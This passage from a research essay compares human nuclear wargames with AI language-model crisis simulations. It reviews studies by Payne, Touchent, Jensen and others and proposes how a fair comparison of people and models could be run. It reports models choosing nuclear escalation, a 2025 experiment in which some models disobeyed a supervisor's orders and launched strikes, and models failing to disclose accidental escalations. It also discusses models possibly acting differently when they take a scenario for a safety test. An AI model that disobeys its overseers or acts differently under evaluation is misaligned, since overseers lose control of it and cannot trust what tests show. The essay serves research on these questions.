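Scenario writers also had trouble making such events believable. Schelling found it "extremely difficult" to write a plausible story in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact reached nuclear war step by step without both sides doing foolish things. According to the blog post *DeWeerd* (2007), Harvey DeWeerd, who wrote the scenarios for two of the three RAND crisis games, observed that designers often start with the crisis they want and then fill in the events leading up to it. Michaels, citing DeWeerd, adds that when players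 did use nuclear weapons, they often did so because the designers had stretched the scenario's realism to meet their clients' demands.

If Michaels is right, nuclear use should be rarer in games that make players deal with politics. Nuclear weapons were used in two of the 26 Cold War games that Pauly studied and in eight of the 15 Taiwan games. This difference fits the prediction and would occur by chance only about one time in 500, but the failing invasions in the Taiwan games could also explain it.

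The Taiwan games meet only part of Michaels's test. In most of the games where China used nuclear weapons first, the China team faced a failing invasion and had an aim that a nuclear strike might achieve, such as keeping a foothold on the island. This partly meets the first two conditions. But Control's automatic approval replaced a decision by political leaders, so the last two conditions were largely missing. The games therefore left out the point at which China's leaders might have refused, though this does not show that they would have.

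Azure Dragon is harder for Michaels to explain, because the American team discussed Chinese red lines and still used nuclear weapons. Players can evidently consider the politics of nuclear use and choose it when the alternative is imminent defeat. It was only one game, but it suggests that a missing political layer is not the whole explanation.

Michaels also addresses Herman Kahn's objection that many wars would have seemed implausible in advance. When Kahn told colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, they found the result too implausible. Michaels replies that analysts still have to base their assumptions on how governments have behaved, and should explain any departure from that record. This is a fair demand of anyone who uses a scenario to justify a new weapon. It is less useful for judging whether nuclear war could happen, because governments can start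 wars for reasons that look foolish to outsiders.

His own evidence shows how unreliable judgements of plausibility can be. Warsaw Pact exercises commonly assumed that NATO would attack first. Western officials would have dismissed the idea as absurd, partly because the allies could never have agreed to it, but according to Raymond Garthoff, Moscow took it seriously. A scenario can therefore seem implausible to well-informed observers and still influence the leaders who would make the decision. Soviet leaders could have launched a nuclear attack because they wrongly expected one from NATO.

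### What the record since 1945 can settle

Michaels lists more than a dozen wars and crises with a nuclear dimension, from the Berlin blockade to the war in Ukraine. He cites a review in which Bruno Tertrais found threats, alerts and contingency plans, but no evidence that any government had intended to use nuclear weapons. This is evidence that the restraint seen in most games is realistic, although researchers know less about what leaders said in private in some countries than in others.

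The record is too short to give a precise rate. If the thirteen cases were independent and equally dangerous, a risk of up to 21 per cent per crisis would be compatible with no nuclear use. The chance of all thirteen passing without nuclear use would be about 35 per cent at the 8 per cent rate from Pauly's games, and about 1 in 20,000 at the 53 per cent rate from the Taiwan games. The Taiwan rate is therefore far too high for the typical crisis since 1945.

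But many of the thirteen cases may never have brought leaders close to a decision. Michaels himself regards the war scare over Able Archer in 1983 as closer to a myth. If only four of the cases were real tests, a risk as high as about 53 per cent in each would still be compatible with the record. Luck may also have played a part. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Sorensen doubted that anyone could put a number on the risk, but a single peaceful outcome cannot show that Kennedy's estimate was wrong.

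Real leaders have also avoided many of the situations in which games begin. The probability that a crisis turns nuclear is the probability that it becomes a major war, multiplied by the probability of nuclear use in such a war:

P(nuclear use) = P(major war) × P(nuclear use given major war)

If one crisis in twenty became a major war between nuclear powers, and half of those wars went nuclear, the risk per crisis would be 2.5 per cent, and thirteen crises would pass without nuclear use about 72 per cent of the time. A game that begins three weeks into an invasion tests only the chance that such a war goes nuclear. The record since 1945 provides almost no evidence about that chance, because no such war has occurred. High rates of nuclear use in war games can therefore be accurate despite the long record of non-use in real crises.

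Some real cases come close to the conditions that players faced:

| Condition in the games | Closest real case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a conventional war | The United States in Vietnam | Defeat did not threaten the American state |
| Heavy losses during an invasion | Russia in Ukraine | Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia was still making limited gains when Michaels wrote |
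| An army close to collapse | Israel in October 1973 | The collapse did not come, and the attackers had no nuclear weapons |
| Confrontation between nuclear powers | The Cuban missile crisis | The two sides settled before a war began |
| A limited nuclear attack by the enemy | None | No nuclear-armed state has suffered one |

The first two cases are good evidence that a government can accept defeat or terrible losses without using nuclear weapons, at least when its survival is not at stake. When the Soviet Union broke up, its leaders even lost an entire state without using them, though they faced no invading army. In all three cases, leaders showed the kind of restraint that appears in most free-play games.

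Israel's experience in 1973 is more worrying. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly considered a nuclear demonstration when he feared that Egypt and Syria would overrun the country. The theory of the desperate gamble predicts nuclear use in that situation, and many of the China teams fired in a similar one. The Israeli army recovered, so we can't tell from this case what the government would have done if Dayan's fear had come true.

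The last row of the table has no real-world decisions to compare with play. As League and Dawson observe, nobody has fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no data on decisions at the top of the escalation ladder. No president has yet had to choose how to respond to a nuclear strike, as American players did in the Taiwan games when they responded to a Chinese strike with conventional weapons.

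## What AI models have done in crisis games

Researchers have tested AI language models in invented crises with nuclear options since at least 2024. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games that three models played against each other. Yet one of those models, GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to a set of multiple-choice questions later that year. A model's behaviour in a crisis evidently depends heavily on the rules and the prompt. Newer models have superseded all those tested, so the results may not hold for current systems.

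### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. One side led State Alpha, which had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had a much larger army. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

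In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would really do. Both sides chose at the same time from an escalation ladder of 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each step a number between −95 and 1,000 for scoring, but showed the models only the descriptions.

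The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was bigger. Threats against cities were an exception and earned little until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A lead of five points won the game outright. To imitate the confusion of war, the program gave each nuclear signal, threat or attack a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being raised by one to three steps. Only the side whose action had changed knew that it was an accident.

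### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne gives a figure of 95 per cent for two different outcomes, each of which occurred in 20 of the 21 games. The first is that both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The second is that at least one side reached step 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical use. King's College London's article *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first in its headline but quotes Payne giving the second.

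Even so, the label "tactical use" is too strong. Steps 450, 575 and 725 are nuclear strikes, but 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, and a game in which a model jumped straight to such a threat would still count as tactical use. Payne writes that states made these threats three times without anyone having crossed the nuclear threshold. If that happened in three separate games, and no nuclear strike followed in any of them, the share of games with a nuclear strike would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 per cent.

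Accidents may have inflated the count too. A side that chose to move tactical nuclear weapons forward (step 175) would fire one if the program raised that action by three steps. Payne's totals for all-out nuclear war include accidents, so the totals for tactical use probably do as well. Probably fewer than 20 games included a deliberate nuclear strike, but the number would have to be far lower to resemble the two in 26 that Pauly found in the Cold War records.

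The next table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level, counting a game against itself twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Step 450 or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised the lower step it had chosen.

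The rate per decision was much lower than the rate per game. The models made 658 decisions, one for each side in each of 329 turns. Payne's data on how opponents reacted include 28 choices of step 450 or higher, the level Payne calls tactical use. Those data exclude the two final choices in each game, which had no later turn, so the total is at most 70. Between 4 and 11 per cent of decisions therefore reached that level. An average game contained about 31 decisions, and if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reaching it, about 80 per cent of games would include at least one such choice. Signals and milder threats were far more common. At least 268 decisions, or 41 per cent, involved some kind of nuclear signal, threat or attack.

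### Deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2 was the most variable of the three models. When it played itself in a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. This must be the one game of the 21 in which neither side reached step 450. GPT-5.2 reached that step in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and lost all four of those games that it played against other models. With deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it reached step 450 in all eight appearances and won six.

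Payne attributes the change to time pressure. In one game, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", and won by firing a tactical nuclear weapon. The opponent had no turn left to retaliate, so the strike was safe within the game, although it looks like a desperate gamble.

As Payne acknowledges, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. In one, the models read that an enemy nuclear attack was coming and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat would destroy the nation, so "all options must be considered". A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading this is partly following its briefing. Payne does report that GPT-5.2 held back even in the first of these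 scenarios in early rounds, when the program did not enforce a deadline. That suggests the deadline mattered, but Payne doesn't say how many of those rounds there were.

The models could also respond very differently to the same briefing. When told that an enemy strike was coming, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. Claude wrote that the intelligence was only moderately reliable, returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and eventually won.

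None of the models chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took was to pull their forces back to the starting line, which they did 45 times (about 7 per cent of decisions). Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules may be a simpler explanation. If only one side conceded, it lost territory to the other, and a ceasefire proposal could not end the game, so a model gained nothing by conceding. In the CSIS-MIT games, by contrast, players could end the war by agreeing on terms. The rules don't explain everything, though. GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear use for 40 turns against a copy of itself, yet neither side tried even a small gesture of restraint to calm the crisis.

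Escalation seldom made the other side back down. Models chose step 450 or higher 28 times with a turn still to come, and the opponent de-escalated after only four of those choices. Accidents made matters worse because opponents took them for deliberate attacks. On 46 turns, the program simulated an accident by raising a model's action. Payne invited the models, in their prompts, to tell their opponents when this happened, but none did.

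### GPT-5.1 on both sides of a war over Taiwan

Simulations in which one model played both sides produced much less nuclear use. Keay and Peters (2026) based the simulations in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* on Azure Dragon, their tabletop exercise at the Heritage Foundation. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 data from the human game and their theory of how a limited nuclear war might stay limited. The model then controlled both China and the United States. It ran each version of the scenario 100 times, with random changes to assumptions such as the military balance and the unity of alliances.

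In the version closest to the human game Azure Dragon, GPT-5.1 made the United States use nuclear weapons first in about 5 per cent of runs and China in about 15 per cent, so the war went nuclear in roughly one run in five. The American players in Azure Dragon had used nuclear weapons. A single human game can't show which result is more realistic, but the model clearly did not just copy the story in its data.

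Other versions wrote nuclear war into the scenario. When the United States was made to strike Chinese invasion forces early, China replied with tactical nuclear weapons in about a quarter of runs, and 13.7 per cent ended in a general nuclear exchange. That percentage is impossible with exactly 100 runs, so Keay and Peters must have left some out or calculated the share differently. When China began with a strike on Guam, 37 per cent of runs ended in negotiation and 22 per cent in stalemate.

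Keay and Peters recommend that the United States have more tactical nuclear weapons. When these were added to the scenario, Chinese first use fell from 15 to about 10 per cent of runs, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance almost 30 per cent of the time. American victories rose from 21 to 35 per cent, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, the model had already been exposed to the theory that its results were supposed to test.

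The model also determined what each attack achieved. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a language model in this role controls both what a government attempts and what happens as a result. Escalation can come from its rulings as well as from the players' choices. The same model played both governments, so neither could truly surprise the other, and the simulations left out the misunderstanding between opponents that Schelling valued in human games.

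### Experts and older models in the same crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early test, in which eight copies of the same model led eight countries for 14 simulated days, with no human players. Among the four models that companies had trained for public use, nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21 per cent of actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. The base version of GPT-4, which had no such training, chose nuclear attacks for about 7 per cent of its actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which some of 12 later models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

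*Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford, came closer to a real comparison. Its final version included 214 experts in 48 teams. They played advisers to the American president after Chinese militia boats harassed an aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had killed Chinese crew members.

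The researchers gave the same material to three OpenAI models and compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. These counts are weak evidence of agreement because, with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the gap on an action that about half the teams chose would have to reach roughly 18 percentage points to be significant.

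The 21 actions did not include nuclear use. The most violent choices were to fire on Chinese vessels in the first move and to "Invade/Attack" in the second. The teams also described their plans in their own words and could have included a nuclear strike, but the comparison counted only the listed actions. The study therefore can't show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

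All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets while a person controlled the firing. GPT-3.5 was 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though these were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

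The models were poor at representing a group of different people. Each model wrote out the discussion of a whole team, and its imaginary players nearly always agreed. When the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath, the choices did not differ significantly. The prompt also told the models to behave as much like people as possible, so where their choices differed from the experts', they had failed to imitate people. The same models might have given different advice if asked for their own recommendation.

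### Later tests of the same models

No later study appears to have put experts and newer models through the same crisis with nuclear use as an option. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) leaves expert answers to its questions for future work. The benchmark, from CSIS and the technology company Scale AI, is the largest test so far, with about 380,000 answers from eight models. Half of its 151 scenarios concern escalation. In these, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

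Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it sometimes chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use and sometimes a non-nuclear option.

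In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models each advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest over a scarce resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The models were told that the state's leaders expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in every English run, even when its side was certain to win without one.

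| Test of GPT-5.2 | Decision | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against an opponent | Reached step 450 in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with deadline | 12 to 20 turns at most against an opponent | Reached step 450 in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | One final move, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer | Under 2% of answers |

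The scenarios differ in how much reason they give GPT-5.2 to use nuclear weapons, as they do in games with people, so none of these rows should be taken as the model's natural rate of nuclear use. Touchent removed retaliation and told the model to win, while many of Jensen and colleagues' questions described crises in which few advisers would recommend a nuclear strike.

Other models' launch decisions in Touchent's test depended more on the situation. Claude Opus 4.6, in English, launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing badly and in none when it was level or ahead, as the theory of the desperate gamble predicts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 launched more often when level (33 per cent of runs) than when losing (10 per cent), though with 30 runs for each condition, this reversal might be due to chance.

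The most recent results come from an informal test of models released later in 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Despite the title, this strike was not nuclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern, so models of the same generation from one company can differ.

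### Why models escalate

The best evidence concerns prompts, because researchers can change them and observe the effect. In the scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. The briefing and the rewards were identical in all three cases.

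Changes in wording do not always have such large effects. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and did not change significantly for the other five. Changing the country often had a larger effect. Across the models, the rate averaged 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

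Whether a model is playing to win or giving advice may matter more than any single phrase. Payne's rules and Touchent's prompt both rewarded a model for beating its opponent. Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and gave no score, and their models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons. None of these studies changed only the goal, so this explanation remains a guess. It would also fit the high rate of nuclear use among people who played SIGNAL for points.

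Another explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training text. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and Payne adds that much of the Cold War literature treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The country effect fits the idea that models repeat what people have written about particular governments. In a sample of explanations that Jensen and colleagues examined, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which suggests that training text can also supply reasons for restraint.

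Touchent's Japanese results are consistent with this. In the scenario where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used words about morality, human cost or disproportion in 80 per cent of its Japanese runs and 43 per cent of its English ones. It launched in one of the 13 English runs that included such words and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent thinks that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and its survivors may have influenced the models. But five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so training on Japanese texts was not enough to make a model hold back.

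Companies also train models after this first stage, often by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Payne suspects that this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome its reluctance. In one game it chose several tactical strikes but still insisted on sparing population centres. The gap between GPT-4 and its base version in Rivera and colleagues' test is better evidence that later training reduces nuclear use, because the two started from the same model. But that training taught GPT-4 to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and a model that follows instructions closely may use nuclear weapons when a prompt tells it to win.

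Payne also suggests that models may escalate because they feel no fear. Fear probably helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but its absence cannot explain why the same model fires in one test and does not in another. League and Dawson ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. Companies disclose little about how they train their leading models, so outside researchers can change the prompt but can seldom test the other explanations directly.

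## What a fair comparison of people and AI models requires

Models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games in Payne's tournament, while 9 per cent of expert teams did so in the invasion scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of long games between two sides and the second is a share of teams that each made a single plan. A different pair of studies would make experts look more willing than models to use nuclear weapons. Models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers to the escalation questions by Jensen and colleagues, while experts used nuclear weapons in 53 per cent of the CSIS-MIT games about Taiwan.

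News coverage can add to the confusion about what counts as nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In Payne's data, that percentage covers every nuclear-level action, including signals and alerts. After what Payne calls tactical use, opponents de-escalated 14 per cent of the time.

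### From one decision to thirty-one

Payne's 21 games lasted 329 turns, and both sides made a choice in every turn, so an average game contained about 31 decisions. Suppose people played games of that length and each side had a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at every decision. The chance that a whole game would pass without nuclear use is:

0.91³¹ ≈ 0.05

Nuclear use would therefore occur in about 95 per cent of games. A rate per game and a rate per decision measure different things, and the length of the games alone can produce a gap as large as the one between 95 and 9 per cent. This calculation does not show that people and models behave alike.

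The calculation assumes that decisions are independent, that the chance stays constant, and that every game has the average length. The last assumption matters least. Payne's games with a deadline averaged 11.1 turns and the others 21.6. With a constant 9 per cent chance per decision, about 88 per cent of games at the shorter length and 98 per cent at the longer would involve nuclear use, or 92 per cent overall.

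A constant chance of nuclear use throughout a game is much less realistic. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, and China teams in the Taiwan games mostly held back until their invasion was failing. GPT-5.2 often waited until a deadline was close. The risk may therefore be almost zero in the early turns of a game and rise sharply in the last few.

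The result also depends heavily on which human rate goes into the formula:

| Teams in the International Crisis Wargame | Plans with nuclear use | Implied share of 31-decision games |
|---|---|---|
| Second scenario, no cyber weapon | 0% | 0% |
| Both scenarios, all teams | 4% | 72% |
| Second scenario, all teams | 9% | 95% |
| Second scenario, cyber weapon only | 21% | Over 99% |

The zero in the first row comes from only 47 teams, so the true rate could be up to about 6 per cent. Over 31 decisions, that would mean nuclear use in as many as 86 per cent of games. People would have to play Payne's game to show how often they would use nuclear weapons in it, because the rate can't be worked out from single plans.

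Researchers could get a better figure for the models' nuclear use without running new games, because Payne has put his full results online. The most useful figure is how often a side used nuclear weapons when neither side had yet done so, since replying to a nuclear attack is a different decision from starting a nuclear war. Researchers could count those decisions and separate deliberate strikes from threats and accidents.

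### What people and models must share

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people on cognitive tasks, says that both should have the same instructions, response format and tools. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) likewise recommends testing people on the exact items and wording that the models receive. A crisis game has more features to match, and the two studies behind the 95 and 9 per cent differ on all of them:

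| Feature | Payne's tournament | International Crisis Wargame, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Seven crises between unequal nuclear powers | Invasion by an equal power that may strike first |
| Menu of actions | One of 30 steps | Any number of 16 actions, plus a written plan |
| Instructions | Play a leader with a given personality | Act as a national cabinet |
| Reward for winning | Territory, and victory at a set score | None |
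| Who decides | One model | A team of four to six |
| Number of decisions | About 31 per game | One |
| Opponent | A model that moves at the same time | None |

The instructions in Payne's game included a character to play. They described the leader of State Beta as "unpredictable", with a high tolerance for risk and a style that was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated this last phrase when explaining its behaviour. A person playing the same leader might also take more risks than one asked to advise their own government, so human players would need the same description.

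A fixed menu can leave out the answer a player would have preferred. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all their topics, models that rejected the listed options mostly proposed combining them or attaching conditions. Human teams in the International Crisis Wargame also wrote many conditional plans, which a player limited to one step per turn cannot submit.

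The reward for winning may be the most important feature to match. League and Dawson ran three versions of their border-dispute game. In the first, the models set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, but the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so the result is suggestive at best. But it would be unfair to compare a model ordered to win with a person who has no such orders.

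A fair comparison should also account for the reasoning that models write out. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of it, or nearly 1,200 words per decision. No human player would write that much, and the writing itself may affect the choice. In *Human vs. Machine*, models chose more aggressive actions when they first wrote out a discussion among the imaginary players than when they answered directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts.

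A fair comparison also has to account for the opponent. Three pairs of models played Payne's scenario about keeping the trust of allies. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a homeland base, and two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling. If people played only people and models played only models, a difference in nuclear use could come from how provocative the opponents were. Researchers could avoid this by giving everyone the same scripted opponent, or by adding games between a person and a model in which neither side is told whether its opponent is a person or a model.

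Such a test is feasible. If each turn took 15 minutes, an average game from Payne's tournament would last about four hours, and 42 people, each playing one side alone, could repeat all 21 games. That would be enough to distinguish a rate of 95 per cent from one of 50 per cent. Rare events are harder to compare. If 2 per cent of human teams and 4 per cent of models used nuclear weapons in a single decision, a study would need about 1,100 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the whole International Crisis Wargame had 115 teams. A matched test should therefore use situations in which people sometimes use nuclear weapons and sometimes don't, such as a failing invasion.

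### When artificiality cancels out

If people and models play the same game, both face the same artificial situation. Researchers can therefore learn whether models use nuclear weapons more often than people in that game, even if neither group behaves as it would in a real crisis.

Most people want to know about real crises, however. For the comparison to carry over, the artificial setting must change both groups' behaviour by the same amount. Let *a* be the change for models and *b* the change for people, in percentage points:

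difference in the game = difference in a real crisis + (*a* − *b*)

Suppose that models use nuclear weapons in 30 per cent of games and people in 10 per cent. If the lack of real deaths adds 6 points to the human rate and nothing to the models' rate, the rates in a real crisis would be 4 and 30 per cent, a difference of 26 points instead of 20. But if the models treat the scenario as fiction, and this adds 25 points to their rate, they would use nuclear weapons in only 5 per cent of real crises, 1 point above the human rate.

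A fixed last turn or a ban on private talks may affect some players more than others, even when it applies to everyone. The average step GPT-5.2 chose on Payne's numerical scale rose from 78 in games without a deadline to 200 in games with one, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198. The scenarios also differed, but if two models can react so differently to the same change, there is little reason to expect people and models to react alike.

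Other features affect only one group. People may worry about looking reckless in front of colleagues. A model may treat the text as a story and continue it with the most dramatic event, which would raise its rate of nuclear use. It may also treat the text as a safety test and give the answer its developers would approve of, which would lower the rate.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model behaves differently when it takes a wargame to be a test. *Human vs. Machine* emphasised to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players they were simulating were only role-playing as military decision-makers, and the results did not change significantly. But those models are several generations old, and the instruction concerned the simulated players rather than the exercise the model itself was in.

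A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. Payne considered a similar objection, because he had modelled his two states on the Cold War powers. He replied that models copying the Cold War would have managed the crisis carefully, and that three models with the same briefing behaved very differently. This is a good argument that the models weren't replaying events, but they may still have been repeating Cold War strategists, who wrote a great deal about hypothetical wars.

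Researchers could test for these effects by presenting the same crisis to a model as a game, a novel, a safety test and a live request for advice. If the rate of nuclear use changed a lot between these versions, they would know that the artificiality doesn't cancel out when comparing models with people. They can't run the full test on people, because it would be unethical to convince officials that a nuclear war is about to start.

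Comparing how people and models respond to a change in the scenario may be safer than comparing how often each uses nuclear weapons. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave people and models the same survey experiment about judging accuracy. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but often not their size. *Human vs. Machine* found something similar in a simulated crisis. China's attitude affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while the training of the ship's crew affected only GPT-3.5's. Giving people and models the same nuclear game might therefore show fairly reliably whether a deadline makes both more willing to fire, even if it revealed little about how often either would do so in reality.

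### What games between models are evidence of

Panda and Reddie object on more basic grounds to treating games between models as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way of studying human judgement under pressure. Players bring professional habits, institutional knowledge and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview. A game between models has no human players, so it produces data about models and little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat wargaming as a search for the best strategy.

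They also suspect that the models learned from a misleading record. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on adversaries believing the threat. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and records of those discussions rarely become training data. The Cold War game files that Pauly studied contain similar discussions, but nobody has tested whether training a model on such records would make it more cautious.

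Payne partly agrees. He presents his results as findings about how models reason, and writes that simulations with them are useful for strategy "only if properly calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning". But he hopes calibrated models could play thousands of games and explore crises that would be too expensive to study with people. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and analyse debrief notes, and leave the decisions to people.

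League and Dawson accept that games between models are mainly evidence about models. They think that evidence is reason enough to run the games, since governments may increasingly make decisions with the help of AI. They also want to widen the definition of wargaming to include non-human decision-makers.

Panda and Reddie's objection is convincing against treating Payne's 95 per cent as a forecast of what human leaders would do. It does not rule out comparing models with people, which requires human players anyway. But it implies that matching the rate of nuclear use would not be enough, because people and models could reach the same rate in different ways. In *Human vs. Machine*, 65 per cent of the human teams that chose de-escalation in the first move acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. With only 48 human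 teams, the margins of error are wide, but a count of each action over the whole game would not show this kind of difference.

### Proposals for calibration

Running one model many times cannot show how far it differs from people. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a precise but wrong answer. They suggest three outside standards: mathematically optimal play, decisions in historical crises, and human play. Optimal play depends on how the game is scored, so the optimal move in a badly designed game could be a nuclear strike. There has been no nuclear war to compare with, and a model may have memorized how a famous crisis ended. Human play is therefore the most direct standard for the decision to use nuclear weapons, although it has the same external validity problems as any wargame.

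The first proposed experiment would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model. The model would either choose moves from a menu or write its own, and it would either be given a goal or choose one, making four combinations. A few hundred runs should show whether the goal or the menu causes more escalation. Adding about 25 human teams to each combination would allow a matched test of people and models, with fewer teams than the International Crisis Wargame had.

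*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which reports a bargaining game over Greenland played only by models, also recommends that policy students or experts play it with the same eight actions and role descriptions. Jensen and colleagues put off collecting expert answers because experts can disagree sharply, so a useful baseline would need many people with different backgrounds.

A human baseline also has to record who took part. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, a report should give the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If there was no human test, the report should explain why. Researchers who run crisis games could adopt the same rules with little change.

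Repeated runs of a model should not count as separate people. In *Human vs. Machine*, each set of 80 simulated games came from a single model, so those games are closer to 80 measurements of one player. They can show how consistent that player is, but comparing the variety of human opinion with the variety among models requires many different models.

### Is the average expert the right standard?

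*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education as the human standard. That makes sense for testing general abilities, but hardly anyone in such a sample would advise a president on nuclear weapons. Experts seem the more natural choice for a crisis game, although the evidence is mixed on whether they are more cautious than the public.

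Experts can also differ so much that their average means little. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London within a month. Their answers ranged from 0.02 per cent to 0.000000005 per cent. The highest answer alone brings the ordinary average of the eight to at least 0.0025 per cent, however low the other seven are. The forecasters were not deciding whether to fire, but people who disagree this much about the danger may well disagree about what to do.

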